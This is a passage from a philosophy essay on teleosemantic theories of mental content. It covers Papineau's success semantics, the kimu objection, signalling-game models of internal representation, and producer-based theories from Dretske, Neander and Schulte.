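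Papineau's more careful version of the formula allows for this by defining a belief's content as the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it prompts, provided that the other beliefs behind those actions are also true. If the tiger is right about the route, the depth of the pool and so on, the action in each column needs only water in the valley to succeed.

### The kimu

If a state serves only one aim, there are no other aims to compare. This matters for a story Paul Pietroski told in 1992 as an objection to theories like Millikan's and Papineau's. The kimu are colour-blind creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt them at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a state that red things cause, along with a tendency to approach whatever causes it. This kimu climbs a hill every morning for a better view of the red sunrise. Snorf are bad at climbing hills, so the kimu and its descendants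 survive, and the mutation spreads.

Pietroski thinks the new state obviously represents red. But approaching red things has helped the kimu only by taking them away from snorf, so on an output-based theory the state represents something like the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this hard to believe, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one in front of it. It would also walk straight up to a red flag planted among snorf.

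Both interpretations predict the same walk, so the flag example doesn't show which is right. If the state represents red, the kimu has seen the flag correctly and is about to be unlucky, but if it represents the absence of snorf, the kimu has made a mistake.

Papineau replies that Pietroski's readers are probably imagining kimu with a general-purpose visual system that could also help them find apples or avoid blood. If the state did serve many such ends, its content would be the condition that all of them required, which could well be the presence of something red. But the kimu in the story use the state only to avoid one danger, and Papineau thinks it is natural enough to read it as being about that danger.

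Millikan and Carolyn Price also defend this interpretation, but on different grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan separates the properties that a state represents from those that cause it. She argues that a tortoise can represent something as food even though nutritiousness is invisible and so cannot cause what the tortoise sees. Price argues that avoiding snorfs gives a kimu a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red does.

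Papineau's reply seems right about the kimu with many aims but is less convincing about the kimu with one, because it is hard to reconcile with his own use of specific functions. He holds that the desire for sex is for sexual activity rather than conception, since conception may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the desire. Similarly, the more immediate effect of the mechanism that moves a kimu towards red things is to get it to the red thing, and whether there are snorf there depends on other things. By this reasoning, the state might represent red even in a kimu with a single aim. Papineau could answer that reaching red things does not by itself benefit a kimu, but catching a fly does not benefit a frog either unless the frog swallows it.

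### Many beliefs behind one action

The careful version of the formula looks circular, because it explains what makes one belief true by assuming that others are true. One could try to avoid this by considering only actions that rest on a single belief. But as Papineau points out, the only beliefs that can prompt an action on their own are beliefs about means, such as the belief that going down to the valley will get one a drink. The belief that there is water in the valley leads to action only through beliefs of this kind, so the restricted theory would not explain what makes it true.

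Papineau's answer is to find the contents of all the beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations. Nanay sets out the procedure with a belief B1 that contributes to three actions:

- Action A1 succeeds if B1, B2 and B3 are all true.
- Action A2 succeeds if B1, B4 and B5 are all true.
- Action A3 succeeds if B1, B6 and B7 are all true.

The conditions under which each action succeeds are known, and the contents of the seven beliefs are the unknowns. B1's content must fit all three lines. B2 to B7 also have their own lines, where they combine with other beliefs. No belief has to get its content before the rest, so the circularity is not a problem. The tiger's W and G were a small example with two unknowns.

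With this method, the theory can also cover beliefs that are several inferences away from action. If those beliefs are true and the inferences are valid, the resulting belief about how to achieve the aim will be true and the action will succeed. However, the method requires beliefs to occur in different combinations, because if two beliefs always acted together, no comparison could determine which of them was responsible for which part of the success condition.

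### Conditions that nobody has beliefs about

An action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. In an example from the philosopher John Perry, which Dokic and Engel quote, someone reaches for a glass of water to drink from it. If gravity were much weaker, the water would fly out over their face. If true beliefs guaranteed success, everyone who reached for a glass would need a belief about the strength of gravity. Perry calls this "overburdening" belief. Robert Brandom makes a similar point about ignorance. If someone tries to pick up a glass that is glued to the table, they did not believe it was glued, but it doesn't follow that they believed it wasn't.

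Whyte's solution was to add to every action one general belief that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this fails however we define the extra belief. If it is a belief people need in order to be motivated to act, its truth doesn't guarantee success, because people often act believing only that what they are trying has some chance of working. If it is instead whatever belief would, if true, complete the guarantee of success, then the guarantee holds by definition and the theory is empty.

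Dokic and Engel reply that the missing beliefs are implicit. The experience of picking up a glass puts someone in a position to know that it wasn't glued down, even if they never thought about it. But González de Prado Salas (2018) points out in *Still Unsuccessful* that it is success that can justify the belief that there was no obstacle. The theory needs a false belief to explain failure, and someone who has just failed to lift a glass has no such justification.

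González de Prado Salas also argues that the problem would remain even if people did have beliefs that ruled out every obstacle. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling may cook fresh pasta in it, which fails if the pasta is rotten. They may also use the water to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta makes no difference to the thermometer, but enough salt in the water does, because it raises the boiling point. Comparing the two actions removes the conditions about pasta and salt from the belief's content. The belief would still include the conditions that the air pressure is not very low and that nobody knocks the pot over, because both actions depend on them. Comparing further actions would remove some of these conditions, but there might always be others shared by everything the person is disposed to do. The difficulty is worse for young children and animals, who can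 do fewer things with each belief.

Two revisions of the theory give up the claim that truth guarantees success. Nanay proposes that a correct representation only makes success more likely. He limits this claim to "pragmatic representations", the states that directly guide a movement, for example by representing how far away an apple is and how wide to open one's hand. He argues that these are not beliefs, using a demonstration in which people throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first and then adjust. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to readjust, although their beliefs about where the basket is don't change while they do. Nanay's version avoids the objection about gravity by covering only the states closest to movement, so it doesn't explain beliefs, which can combine with many different desires.

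Simon Blackburn keeps the theory general by starting from successful action. On his view, a true belief need not lead to success, but when actions based on it succeed, and not by accident, they succeed partly because the world is as the belief represents it. González de Prado Salas replies that what counts as explaining a success depends on who is asking. To explain how a bird caught an insect, someone studying flight might describe the air, while someone else might describe the insect's path.

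Because Papineau's theory already relies on functions, it can also limit a state's content to conditions specific to that state, the restriction that excluded gravity from the content of the frog's signal. The condition that nobody knocks the pot over is not specific to the belief that the water is boiling, because people don't normally knock over pots of cold water either. This restriction removes most of the obstacles on González de Prado Salas's list without any need to compare actions. However, true beliefs then guarantee success only in normal circumstances. Dokic and Engel refuse to accept this, because they want Ramsey's principle to hold without exception. The weaker principle seems to be enough for finding out what a belief is about. It requires an account of what is normal for a belief, which is harder to give for something a person learned last week than for a frog's signal.

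### Beliefs that never guide action

Many people have beliefs about distant galaxies or the early history of the Earth, and most of these beliefs will never affect what anyone does. Papineau replies that the theory doesn't require a belief to guide any actual behaviour. A belief's truth condition is the condition under which acting on it would satisfy the person's desires. For example, someone who believes that a comet passed the Earth 10,000 years ago would act on that belief if offered a bet on it.

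The same reply is standard for partial beliefs, but it is weaker there. In an example from *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, Ida is only 50 per cent confident of something. If she accepts a free bet that pays $500 if it is false, her action succeeds when what she half-believes is false. Papineau, like Dokic and Engel, would consider only what Ida would do if she were fully convinced. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* rejects this reply. The reply needs a way to identify the full belief that corresponds to Ida's half-belief without relying on the content they share.

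Some beliefs could never guide a successful action. If my belief that all my actions will fail is true, no action I base on it will succeed. The same goes for the belief that there are no agents. To deal with these cases, Papineau relies on the fact that beliefs have parts. The concept of an agent also appears in useful beliefs, such as the belief that an agent is hiding behind a tree. It gets its content from what it contributes to the success conditions of those beliefs, and it keeps that content in beliefs that cannot guide successful action.

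Blackburn applies success semantics to the parts of a thought from the start. As González de Prado Salas explains the view, a mental name refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing that name succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. A thought that nobody ever acts on can then get its content from names and concepts that people use all the time.

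The appeal to parts also accounts for thoughts that nobody has had before. Papineau's example is "old tables make good toothpicks". Selection could have favoured the system that builds thoughts out of concepts, even though it could not have favoured this thought itself. Similarly, a honeybee's dance can direct other bees to a place that no bee has ever danced about. Papineau leaves open whether this extends to beliefs about morality or mathematics, where it is unclear how a belief's truth could help cause an action to succeed.

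### New desires and hopeless ones

Critics have also objected to the first step of Papineau's theory, that a desire is for the effect it has the function of producing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several counterexamples. If John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, his desire has no history in which it could have acquired a function. A desire to commit suicide has a clear content, but carrying it out can never have been rewarding or helped anyone to reproduce. A desire for sunny weather or a desire to change the past cannot help bring about what it is for.

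A new desire is not always a problem, because learning can also give a state its function, as when a person comes to want ice cream by finding it pleasant to eat. But this doesn't explain John's desire to bury his phone, which he has never done before. The best reply is again that desires have parts. Some basic desires and beliefs get their contents from functions and from success, and this gives contents to the concepts they contain. John can then combine his concepts of burying, phones and magnolias in an entirely new desire. Likewise, someone can want the weather to be sunny because their concept of sunny weather already has a content from beliefs they use to decide when to hang out the washing.

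Papineau makes this reply for beliefs, and the encyclopedia suggests that he could make it for desires too, although someone would still have to work out the details. The reply depends heavily on the basic desires, because everything else gets its content from them. Dokic and Engel deny that one can explain what satisfies a desire without appealing to beliefs. If they are right, then even in the basic cases a single condition has to settle both what the belief represents and what the desire is for. The reply also works only for states made of parts that recur in other states. It would not cover an animal without such states, but there is also little reason to think that such an animal wants to change the past.

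## Content passed back through a chain of internal consumers

Success semantics explains what a belief is about by the actions it helps to cause. Many brain states occur too early in processing for this to work. When light from a table reaches someone's eyes, their visual system registers many edges before it registers a table. These edge states combine with one another, and none of them produces an action by combining with a desire.

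Papineau extends his schema to such states by allowing the consumer to be something other than a motor system. It can be a mechanism whose purpose is to produce further representations. His example is an edge detector whose outputs go to a mechanism that constructs representations of whole objects. He says only that this object-builder treats the outputs in ways that suit edges, but one can fill in the four steps:

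1. R is the state the detector produces when there is a sharp line of contrast at a certain place in view. The consumer is the object-builder, and its response B is to put the boundary of an object at that place.
2. The end E is an accurate representation of the objects in view.
3. Putting a boundary there contributes to E only if an object has an edge there. That is C.
4. R represents an edge at that place.

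R can be false. If a sharp shadow on the floor triggers the detector, the object-builder may put a boundary where no object begins or ends.

Step 2 assumes that the object-builder's outputs already represent objects. Papineau explains their content in the same way, by the mechanisms that use them. A mechanism that guides the hand, for example, succeeds in closing the fingers around a cup only if a cup is there. So we have to work out the signals' contents by starting at the hand and going back to the eye, against the direction in which the signals travel. This doesn't restart the regress of interpreters, because the chain ends in a movement.

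The object-builder uses the same edge state for tables, cups and doors. The edge is common to all these uses, just as the water was common to the tiger's three plans. This is why the edge state does not come to represent tables.

### Specific functions along the chain

Every mechanism in this chain helps the animal survive. If survival were the end E at each stage, the edge state would represent whatever makes it good for survival to put a boundary there. That might include the cup holding something safe to drink. The state that represents the cup would have much the same content, and so would most other states in the animal.

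Specific functions prevent this because they include only the most immediate effect a part is supposed to produce. Suppose someone sees a cup correctly but knocks it over because their arm is weak. Only the arm has failed to do its job. If they pick up the cup but the water in it makes them ill, the arm has done its job too. The object-builder's specific function is therefore just to represent objects, and the edge state has to meet only the conditions needed for the object-builder to do that.

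Taken literally, however, the object-builder's "most immediate effect" is a pattern of firing in some group of neurons. Any input that produced this pattern would be enough, whether or not there was an edge in the world. Papineau's answer works only if we describe the effect as representing an object, and we can do that only after finding the content of the object-builder's outputs. The proposal must therefore explain content in order from the last consumer back to the first.

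Papineau took the idea from a 1995 paper by Neander, in which she concluded that the frog's state represents a small, black thing and not an insect. Papineau thinks she went wrong by assuming that a part of a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful. On that assumption, a healthy edge detector that responds to a shadow is not malfunctioning either, which suggests that its state represents a change in brightness and not the edge of an object.

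### A dance that no bee has performed before

An edge detector needs different states for edges at different places and angles. Some of these states may never have occurred before in this animal or its ancestors, so natural selection cannot have favoured them individually. Millikan accounts for new states by attributing functions to the mechanisms that produce and use them, and her best-known example is the honeybee.

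A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a figure-of-eight dance. The angle between the dance's waggle and the vertical corresponds to the angle between the flight to the nectar and the sun, and another feature of the waggle corresponds to the distance. Artiga gives two examples in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, with illustrative figures. A very quick waggle straight upwards sends other bees 800 metres towards the sun, and a short waggle at a right angle to gravity sends them 200 metres with the sun on their left.

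This correspondence is a mapping rule that assigns a location to every possible dance, including those no bee has performed. Suppose a bee finds nectar 500 metres away, 45 degrees to the right of the sun, and no bee has ever danced for that location. Its dance still represents nectar there, because past dances helped bees find food when they matched the location of nectar according to this rule.

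Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) uses the term "derived proper functions" for functions that an item gets from the functions of the devices that produce it. For example, a chameleon on a surface of a colour that no chameleon has sat on before may turn a new colour. No ancestor benefited from that colour, but it has the function of matching the surface, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to whatever is underneath. A dance that no bee has performed before gets its function from the bee's dancing mechanism in the same way.

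A sceptic can object to mapping rules on the grounds that bees have performed only a finite number of dances, and many rules fit all of them. One such rule agrees with the simple one except that a dance at exactly 45 degrees stands for the opposite direction. Past success seems to support both rules equally. The best reply is that the rule only describes how the bees' mechanisms work. A bee that follows a dance turns the dance's angle into a direction of flight by one process, which works the same way at 44, 45 and 46 degrees, and selection favoured that process. The rule with the exception would describe a different mechanism, with an extra part for 45 degrees. This reply depends on knowing something about the mechanism, which is easier to learn for bees than for most of the brain.

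Mapping rules can give a content to an edge state that has never occurred before, as long as the object-builder handles all edge states by the same process. Derived functions may matter even more for thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the functions behind most concepts plausibly come from sources such as learning or the functions of the mechanisms that produce them, rather than directly from natural selection.

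### Signalling games

Papineau takes it for granted that mechanisms in a chain can acquire the functions his account needs. Artiga supports this assumption with models from evolutionary game theory. They come from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969 and that Brian Skyrms later adapted to evolution. As Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, sets it out, the basic game has four elements:

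- States: the world is in one of several states, each with some probability. Only the sender can observe which.
- Signals: the sender has several signals, which mean nothing at the start.
- Acts: the receiver observes the signal but not the state, and chooses an act.
- Payoffs: each state has one right act. If the receiver chooses it, both players get 1, and otherwise both get 0.

A sender's strategy is a function from states to signals, and a receiver's is a function from signals to acts. A signalling system is a pair of strategies that gives both players a utility of 1 in every state. With two states, two signals and two acts, there are two signalling systems, which differ only in which signal goes with which state.

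The players in a signalling game don't have to understand anything. In the evolutionary version, a strategy spreads through a population at a rate that depends on how far its payoff exceeds the average. With two equally likely states, almost every starting population ends up with a signalling system. That outcome is less certain in other games. If one state is much more likely than the other, receivers may settle on always doing the act that suits the likely state, and then senders gain nothing by sending different signals. With three equally likely states, some populations end up using one signal for two of them.

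Artiga points out that this process satisfies the etiological definition of function. Senders come to send a certain signal in a certain state because doing so benefited them in the past, and sending it in that state is therefore their function. Skyrms does not draw this conclusion. He thinks probabilities are enough to account for the information in signals and that functions are an optional addition.

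It is less obvious what a payoff is for a neuron. Most neurons do not divide, so they have no lineages for selection to act on, as Rathkopf points out. But in these models payoffs belong to strategies, and Artiga notes that it usually doesn't matter whether the same neuron or a descendant uses a strategy next. He borrows three kinds of reward from Cao, although she is sceptical about content in single neurons. Some rewards are local, as when two neurons that are active together strengthen their connection. Others go to a group of neurons that does its task well. The most distant come when the organism reproduces, producing more neurons of the same type.

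### A signal in the middle

In the game most relevant to internal consumers, there is an intermediary between the sender and the receiver. The sender observes which of two equally likely states holds and sends red or blue. The intermediary observes only this signal and sends yellow or green. The receiver observes only the intermediary's signal and chooses an act. All three players get 1 if the act is right for the state and 0 if it is not. One of the signalling systems is:

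| State | Sender's signal | Intermediary's signal | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Yellow | 1 |
| 2 | Blue | Green | 2 |

Each player has four possible strategies, so there are 64 combinations. Four always succeed and four always fail. In the other 56, at least one player does the same thing whatever it observes, so the final act never varies and is right half the time. In Skyrms's simulations, successful chains could evolve from nothing, but very slowly. They evolved much faster if the sender and receiver already had their own signalling systems, because the intermediary then only had to learn to translate between them.

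Red does not directly trigger an act. Artiga does not say what determines the content of signals in these networks, but we can work it out by applying Papineau's schema from the end of the chain. The receiver responds to yellow with act 1, which succeeds only in state 1, so yellow represents state 1. The intermediary responds to red by sending yellow, which leads to act 1, so red also represents state 1.

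In this example red also correlates perfectly with state 1, but a less reliable sender shows that this correlation is not what gives red its content. Suppose that state 1 is a hawk overhead, that a hawk is there at ten of every 100 moments, and that the sender sometimes mistakes a cloud for a hawk. It sends red at all ten hawk moments and at 30 of the other 90. Red leads to yellow, and yellow leads to hiding. Hiding from a hawk is worth 8, feeding when there is no hawk is worth 1, and the other combinations are worth nothing. The players average 1.4 per moment. Without signals they could average at most 0.9, by always feeding.

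*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of content, which differ here. The informational content of a signal is the probability of each state given the signal. For red, this is 25 per cent for a hawk and 75 per cent for no hawk. The functional content is each state's relative contribution to keeping the signal in use. To calculate it, one takes the states in which the signal occurs and the players earn more than they could on average without signals. One then multiplies the gain in each state by the probability of that state given the signal, and scales the results to add up to 1.

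Shea and colleagues define functional content for one sender and one receiver. Their calculation also works for red if we count sending yellow as the response and use the payoffs of the final act. Hiding from a hawk has a payoff of 8, which is 7.1 more than the players could average without signals, while hiding from a cloud has a payoff of 0. Red's functional content is therefore entirely the hawk. A signal that triggers no act can represent a hawk even if it is false three times out of four.

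### Larger networks

The relay answers the difficulty Artiga called isolation, since it shows that a signal can have content about the world without driving the muscles directly. It does not answer the argument from mediation, because red always leads to the same act in the end. Answering that argument takes a network in which several signals together determine the act. The table shows how the models correspond to Artiga's three difficulties.

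| Model | Players | Difficulty | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | A sender, an intermediary and a receiver | Isolation | Touch signals passing from the skin through the brainstem and thalamus to the cortex |
| Several senders | Two senders and a receiver | Connectivity | Locating a sound with two ears |
| Several receivers | A sender and two receivers | Connectivity | A brain directing different parts of the body |
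| Dialogue | Two players who both send and receive | Feedback | Later visual areas changing the activity of earlier ones |

The model with two senders has four states, each with its own right act. One sender can observe only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and sends red or green. The other can observe only whether the state's number is odd or even, and sends blue or yellow. Red with blue leads to act 1, and red with yellow leads to act 2, so no single act follows from red. But if the other sender is right, whichever act follows red succeeds only if the state is 1 or 2, and that is what red represents. The reasoning is the same as for the animal by the pond, whose visual state led to opposite turns. Artiga compares this model with neurons in the brainstem that receive signals from both ears. Different neurons respond most strongly to different delays between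 the two signals, and neither ear alone could provide the horizontal direction of a sound.

Skyrms's model with two receivers fits the brain less closely. The sender chooses a separate signal for each receiver, and no one gets a payoff unless the two receivers act in combination. A firing neuron often sends the same signal to many receivers, which may use it for different purposes. The model also has only three players, while a neuron can have thousands of inputs. Artiga acknowledges that some cognitive structures may be too complicated to model in this way.

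In the dialogue model, player 2 faces one of two decisions and signals to player 1 which one it is. Player 1 then observes whatever matters for that decision and sends back blue or yellow. There are again four states. One decision depends on whether the state is 1 or 2, and the other on whether its number is odd. Since player 1 has only two signals, blue may represent "state 1 or 2" in reply to one question and "state 1 or 3" in reply to the other. It is reasonable for the content of player 1's signal to change with the question, because player 1 makes a different observation for each. In the tiger's case, where it seemed wrong to let the content of its state change with its motives, there was only one observation.

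Artiga illustrates this model with an experiment on macaques. Hupé and colleagues inactivated V5, a visual area beyond the primary visual cortex, by cooling it while the monkeys watched bars move across a checked background. Responses in three earlier visual areas fell, especially when the bars were hard to see, and in some cases stopped. The experiment shows that V5 affects earlier areas, but it is weaker evidence for a dialogue, in which V5 would have to determine which feature of the world those areas represent.

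### Where one mechanism ends and the next begins

All these models start with separate senders and receivers, but Godfrey-Smith and Cao have objected that it is unclear where to draw the boundaries between them in the brain. Artiga's reply about the occipital and fusiform face areas concerned the order of two mechanisms. One could also ask why the receiver is one small region rather than that region and its neighbours.

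Artiga answers with another dispute about faces. In 1999, Gauthier and colleagues trained people to recognise invented objects called Greebles. After training, a region in the right fusiform gyrus no longer responded significantly more to faces than to Greebles. The researchers concluded that the region responds to anything a person has become an expert in recognising. Their opponents replied that the researchers had measured too large a region, which included a neighbouring area that responds to bodies. In Artiga's terms, the opponents were correcting the boundary of the receiver.

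This is a good reason to think the boundaries are not arbitrary. But the researchers drew them based on which stimuli a region responds to, whereas a consumer-based theory must also account for what the region does with its input.

How much the boundaries between consumers matter depends on the model. In the relay, they make no difference to content because all the players share one payoff. If we treat the intermediary and the receiver as one large receiver, it responds to red with act 1, which still yields a payoff only in state 1. The boundaries do matter if each mechanism has a specific function with its own end. If the edge detector's consumer is the object-builder, the detector's state represents an edge. If we merge the object-builder with the system that guides the hand, the end becomes a successful grasp, and the state might represent something to hold on to. Papineau would reply,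 as he did about the frog, that the edge state belongs to the smallest system whose workings we need it to explain. That reply relies heavily on there being one correct way to divide up the visual system.

### The world, the previous signal or the next step

On a consumer-based theory, yellow in the relay represents state 1 rather than red, even though yellow normally occurs when red does and red is its immediate cause. This is because success depends on the state, as we can see from cases where a signal is wrong. Suppose the sender sends red in state 2. The intermediary correctly translates this as yellow, the receiver does act 1, and nobody gets a payoff, although yellow matched red. Now suppose the sender sends blue in state 1 and the intermediary mistranslates it as yellow. The receiver does act 1 and everyone gets a payoff, although yellow did not match the sender's signal.

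A producer-based theory might give a different answer. In the first case only the sender made a mistake, and the intermediary did its job. If yellow's content came from the intermediary's specific function, yellow could well represent red.

Alternatively, red may represent the next step, the sending of yellow. On Millikan's account of pushmi-pullyu representations, it can represent both this step and the state. A signal whose function is to make its consumer produce an effect directs the consumer to produce that effect, so red would describe the world as being in state 1 and direct the intermediary to send yellow. But Artiga argues that this makes every representation directive, because the theory requires every representation to have a consumer that produces some effect. He regards this result as unwelcome, since it would leave no room for purely descriptive states, such as the belief about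 the umbrella.

Some internal signals are probably about other signals. According to predictive processing, the brain contains layers of models, each predicting the input of the layer below and receiving an error signal when the prediction is wrong. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, treat the layers as senders and receivers. They argue that predictions represent things in the world, and that an error signal represents the discrepancy between a prediction and what it predicted.

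Pain and Mann are less settled on what predictions represent. In one place they say that the prediction in a trained rat about to press a lever represents the lever, and in another that it represents the input the layer below is about to receive. They argue that reducing error in the long run and matching the world are the same in practice. If so, we can't tell from a layer's success whether its prediction represents the lever or the input.

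## Theories that fix content by what produces the state

The visual state M of the animal by the pond depends on the pond in the same way whether the animal is thirsty or cold. Producer-based theories rely on this, deriving a state's content from how it is produced and not from what the animal does afterwards. They therefore reject the first premise of the argument from mediation.

### Functions to indicate

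Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) defines a signal's informational content as the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend. In Dretske's stricter definition, a state R indicates a condition C if C holds and, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. Indication in this sense cannot be mistaken. To allow for error, Dretske added that R represents C if R has the function of indicating C, which it may fail to perform.

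In 1986 Dretske applied this idea to marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. The bacteria contain tiny magnets that respond to magnetic north and so steer them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim upwards and die. This is an error if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. But the magnets helped earlier bacteria find sediment only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and if that is their function, they worked correctly. Dretske concluded that the case was not a clear example of error.

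The distance problem, also called the problem of distal content, is to explain why a state represents a distant thing rather than something nearer in the chain of causes, such as light or activity in the retina. Consumer-based theories handle this more easily, because a frog is fed by the insect it catches and not by the light reflected from it. Producer-based theories need some other reason for saying that the frog's state represents the insect.

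### Neander's two clauses

Neander's theory covers sensory and perceptual states. A system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something, and it has a response function if natural selection favoured it for responding in that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her definition, a state R of a sensory system S represents that C is present, and not that some nearer cause is, if:

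1. Natural selection favoured S for producing R in response to C.
2. If natural selection also favoured S for producing R in response to a nearer cause, it did so because this was a means of producing R in response to C, and not the other way round.

Applying the first clause requires knowing which properties of a thing cause the response. Neander's main example is a type of cell in the toad's midbrain, T5(2), that becomes active when a worm crawls past and usually leads the toad to attack. As Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Neander identifies the relevant properties by asking what would have happened if the thing had had one property without another. A piece of cardboard with the right shape and movement still activates the cells, but food without that shape and movement doesn't. So the worm activates the cells because it is small, elongated and moving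 along its own length, and those are the properties the cells represent. By the same reasoning, the state that sends the kimu uphill represents red.

The second clause rules out the light between the worm and the toad as what the state represents. Toads respond to worms by responding to patterns on their retinas, so selection favoured both responses. But responding to the patterns was a means of responding to worms, and not the other way round.

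Neither clause mentions what R causes. Suppose that M takes the value 0 when the animal's visual system detects a pond on the left. This helped the animal's ancestors when they were thirsty and went to drink, and also when they were cold and kept away from the water. M then represents something with the visible features of a pond on the left, whichever way the animal turns and even if it doesn't move. The response must have helped some ancestors, and could only do so through their behaviour. But any mixture of behaviours can provide the benefits, because the benefits only establish that the visual system has a function. Which function it has depends on what the system was responding to.

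The same goes for an edge detector many steps away from any muscle. Papineau had to work back to it from the movements of the hand, finding the content of each later state first, whereas Neander can start at the eye.

However, Neander's second clause may make content too distal. *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) argues that her theory does not solve the distance problem. *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (Garson) describes Schulte's imaginary case of insects that turn red when they eat potassium. Toads need potassium, so they have evolved to catch these insects only when the insects are red. The toads respond to the colour as a means of responding to the potassium, so the clause makes the content "something rich in potassium", but Neander wants perceptual states to represent visible properties.

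The same question arises for the tiger that sees something glittering in a valley. The glitter causes its state W, but water causes the glitter, and responding to glitter is useful as a means of responding to water. If W is a perceptual state with a response function, the second clause favours water. Comparing the tiger's three plans also gave water as the answer, which seems better than glitter, but water isn't the kind of content that Neander had in mind.

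### Many routes to one thing

Dretske's own solution relies on animals that can detect the same thing in more than one way. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat has a state that either the sight or the sound of a rattlesnake can cause. On Dretske's solution, the state represents the snake, which is common to both cases, rather than the visual pattern or the sound, since either can cause the state without the other.

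Perceptual constancy can also give a single sense many routes to one property. A constancy mechanism keeps a perceptual state the same while a property of an object stays the same, even if the stimulation the object causes changes greatly. A sheet of paper, for example, looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. Schulte applies this to toads, whose T5(2) cells can respond to an object 1 cm high both when its image on the retina is 2 degrees high (at about 29 cm) and when it is 32 degrees high (at less than 2 cm). An object of the right size is present every time, though the size of its image varies. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, had already used constancy mechanisms to answer the philosopher Tyler Burge's objection that teleosemantics counts too many states as representations.

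On this view, having many processing steps between the senses and a state helps rule out individual stimuli as the state's content. Each step can discard differences between stimuli that have the same distant cause, so the more steps there are, the worse any one stimulus fits.

But the different stimuli must actually have occurred. Balthazar imagines a species that could recognise a colour in many kinds of light but whose ancestors lived in only one. The same pattern of light was present whenever the state helped those ancestors, so a constancy mechanism they never needed gives us no reason to say that the state represents the colour rather than the pattern.

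Even where the stimuli varied, one could list them all. The toad's state might represent "an image 2 degrees high with signs that the object is far away, or an image 32 degrees high with signs that it is near", and so on for every case. At least one of the listed stimuli is present whenever the object is.

Dretske replied that some animals can always add to the list of stimuli that cause the state. If the kangaroo rat learns to recognise rattlesnakes by smell, the smell will also cause the state, so no finite list stays correct throughout the rat's life. In Garson's version of the point, the rat has a mechanism whose function is to produce the state in response to whatever signs the rat learns to use, but no mechanism whose function is to produce it in response to a particular list.

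Philosophers disagree about whether Dretske's appeal to learning makes misrepresentation possible. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that it does not. The appeal also does not apply to innate perceptual systems that cannot learn new signs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dretske later seems to have stopped requiring learning for all determinate content.

Schulte's reply doesn't depend on learning. He holds that a perceptual state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive one, and that if several are equally natural, it represents the nearest. The first condition rules out a list of causes as the state's content. Under the second, the state represents the insect's redness rather than its potassium. Garson objects that the first condition is ad hoc, since Schulte stipulates that content should not be a list.

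One argument for Schulte's condition is that the entries on the toad's list have little in common except that an object about 1 cm high would produce them, so we need to refer to the object to decide what belongs on the list. If the list instead included everything that makes a healthy toad's visual system produce the state, a healthy toad could never be wrong, which brings back the disjunction problem.

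Colour is a harder case. The light reaching the eye from a surface depends on the illumination multiplied by the proportion the surface reflects. A surface that reflects 80 per cent of 100 units of light sends back 80 units, and so does one that reflects 20 per cent of 400. To see the first as pale and the second as dark, the visual system has to separate two quantities that reach it only as a product. It often succeeds, which is known as colour constancy, but Balthazar argues that all normal cases of an animal seeing a given colour still share some type of stimulation. If so, constancy does not settle whether the animal's state represents the colour or that stimulation.

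### Probabilities without functions

Neuroscientists rarely know why natural selection favoured a particular cell. Many who study early vision present various stimuli and take the cell to represent the one most likely to produce a strong response. Some theorists have tried to turn this practice into a theory of content. Eliasmith's *How Neurons Mean* (2000) points out that a state has far too many causes for causation alone to fix its content. A dog's ancestors, for example, are also among the causes of someone's "dog" state. Eliasmith proposes using statistical dependence to choose among the causes.

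Marius Usher's version, from 2001, has two conditions. As Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, state them, R represents S if and only if:

1. P(R | S) is higher than P(R | S′) for every other candidate S′. In other words, nothing else makes R as likely as S does.
2. P(S | R) is higher than P(S | R′) for every other representation R′. In other words, no other representation makes S as likely as R does.

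These conditions allow for error, as a small change to the example of the hawk and the relay of signals shows. Suppose that, out of 100 moments, a hawk is overhead in ten, a cloud in 60 and clear sky in 30. The sender signals red for nine of the hawks and 30 of the clouds, and otherwise signals blue. The probability of red is 0.9 given a hawk and 0.5 given a cloud, so a hawk meets the first condition. The probability of a hawk is about 0.23 given red and 0.02 given blue, so red meets the second, if these are the only signals we compare. Red therefore represents a hawk, even though it is wrong 30 times out of 39.

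The problem arises at the next step, where the intermediary turns every red signal into yellow and every blue signal into green. The probability of yellow is 0.9 given a hawk but 1 given red. The probability of red is 1 given yellow and 0 given green. By Usher's conditions, yellow therefore represents the red signal and not the hawk.

Sebastián and Artiga make the same objection about vision. When a red object moves past, the brain processes its colour and its motion separately and then combines them in a further state. We would expect the combined state to represent a red moving object, but it correlates at least as well with the earlier state for motion, because the object affects it only through that state. The theory could therefore imply that in ordinary perception we perceive our own brains.

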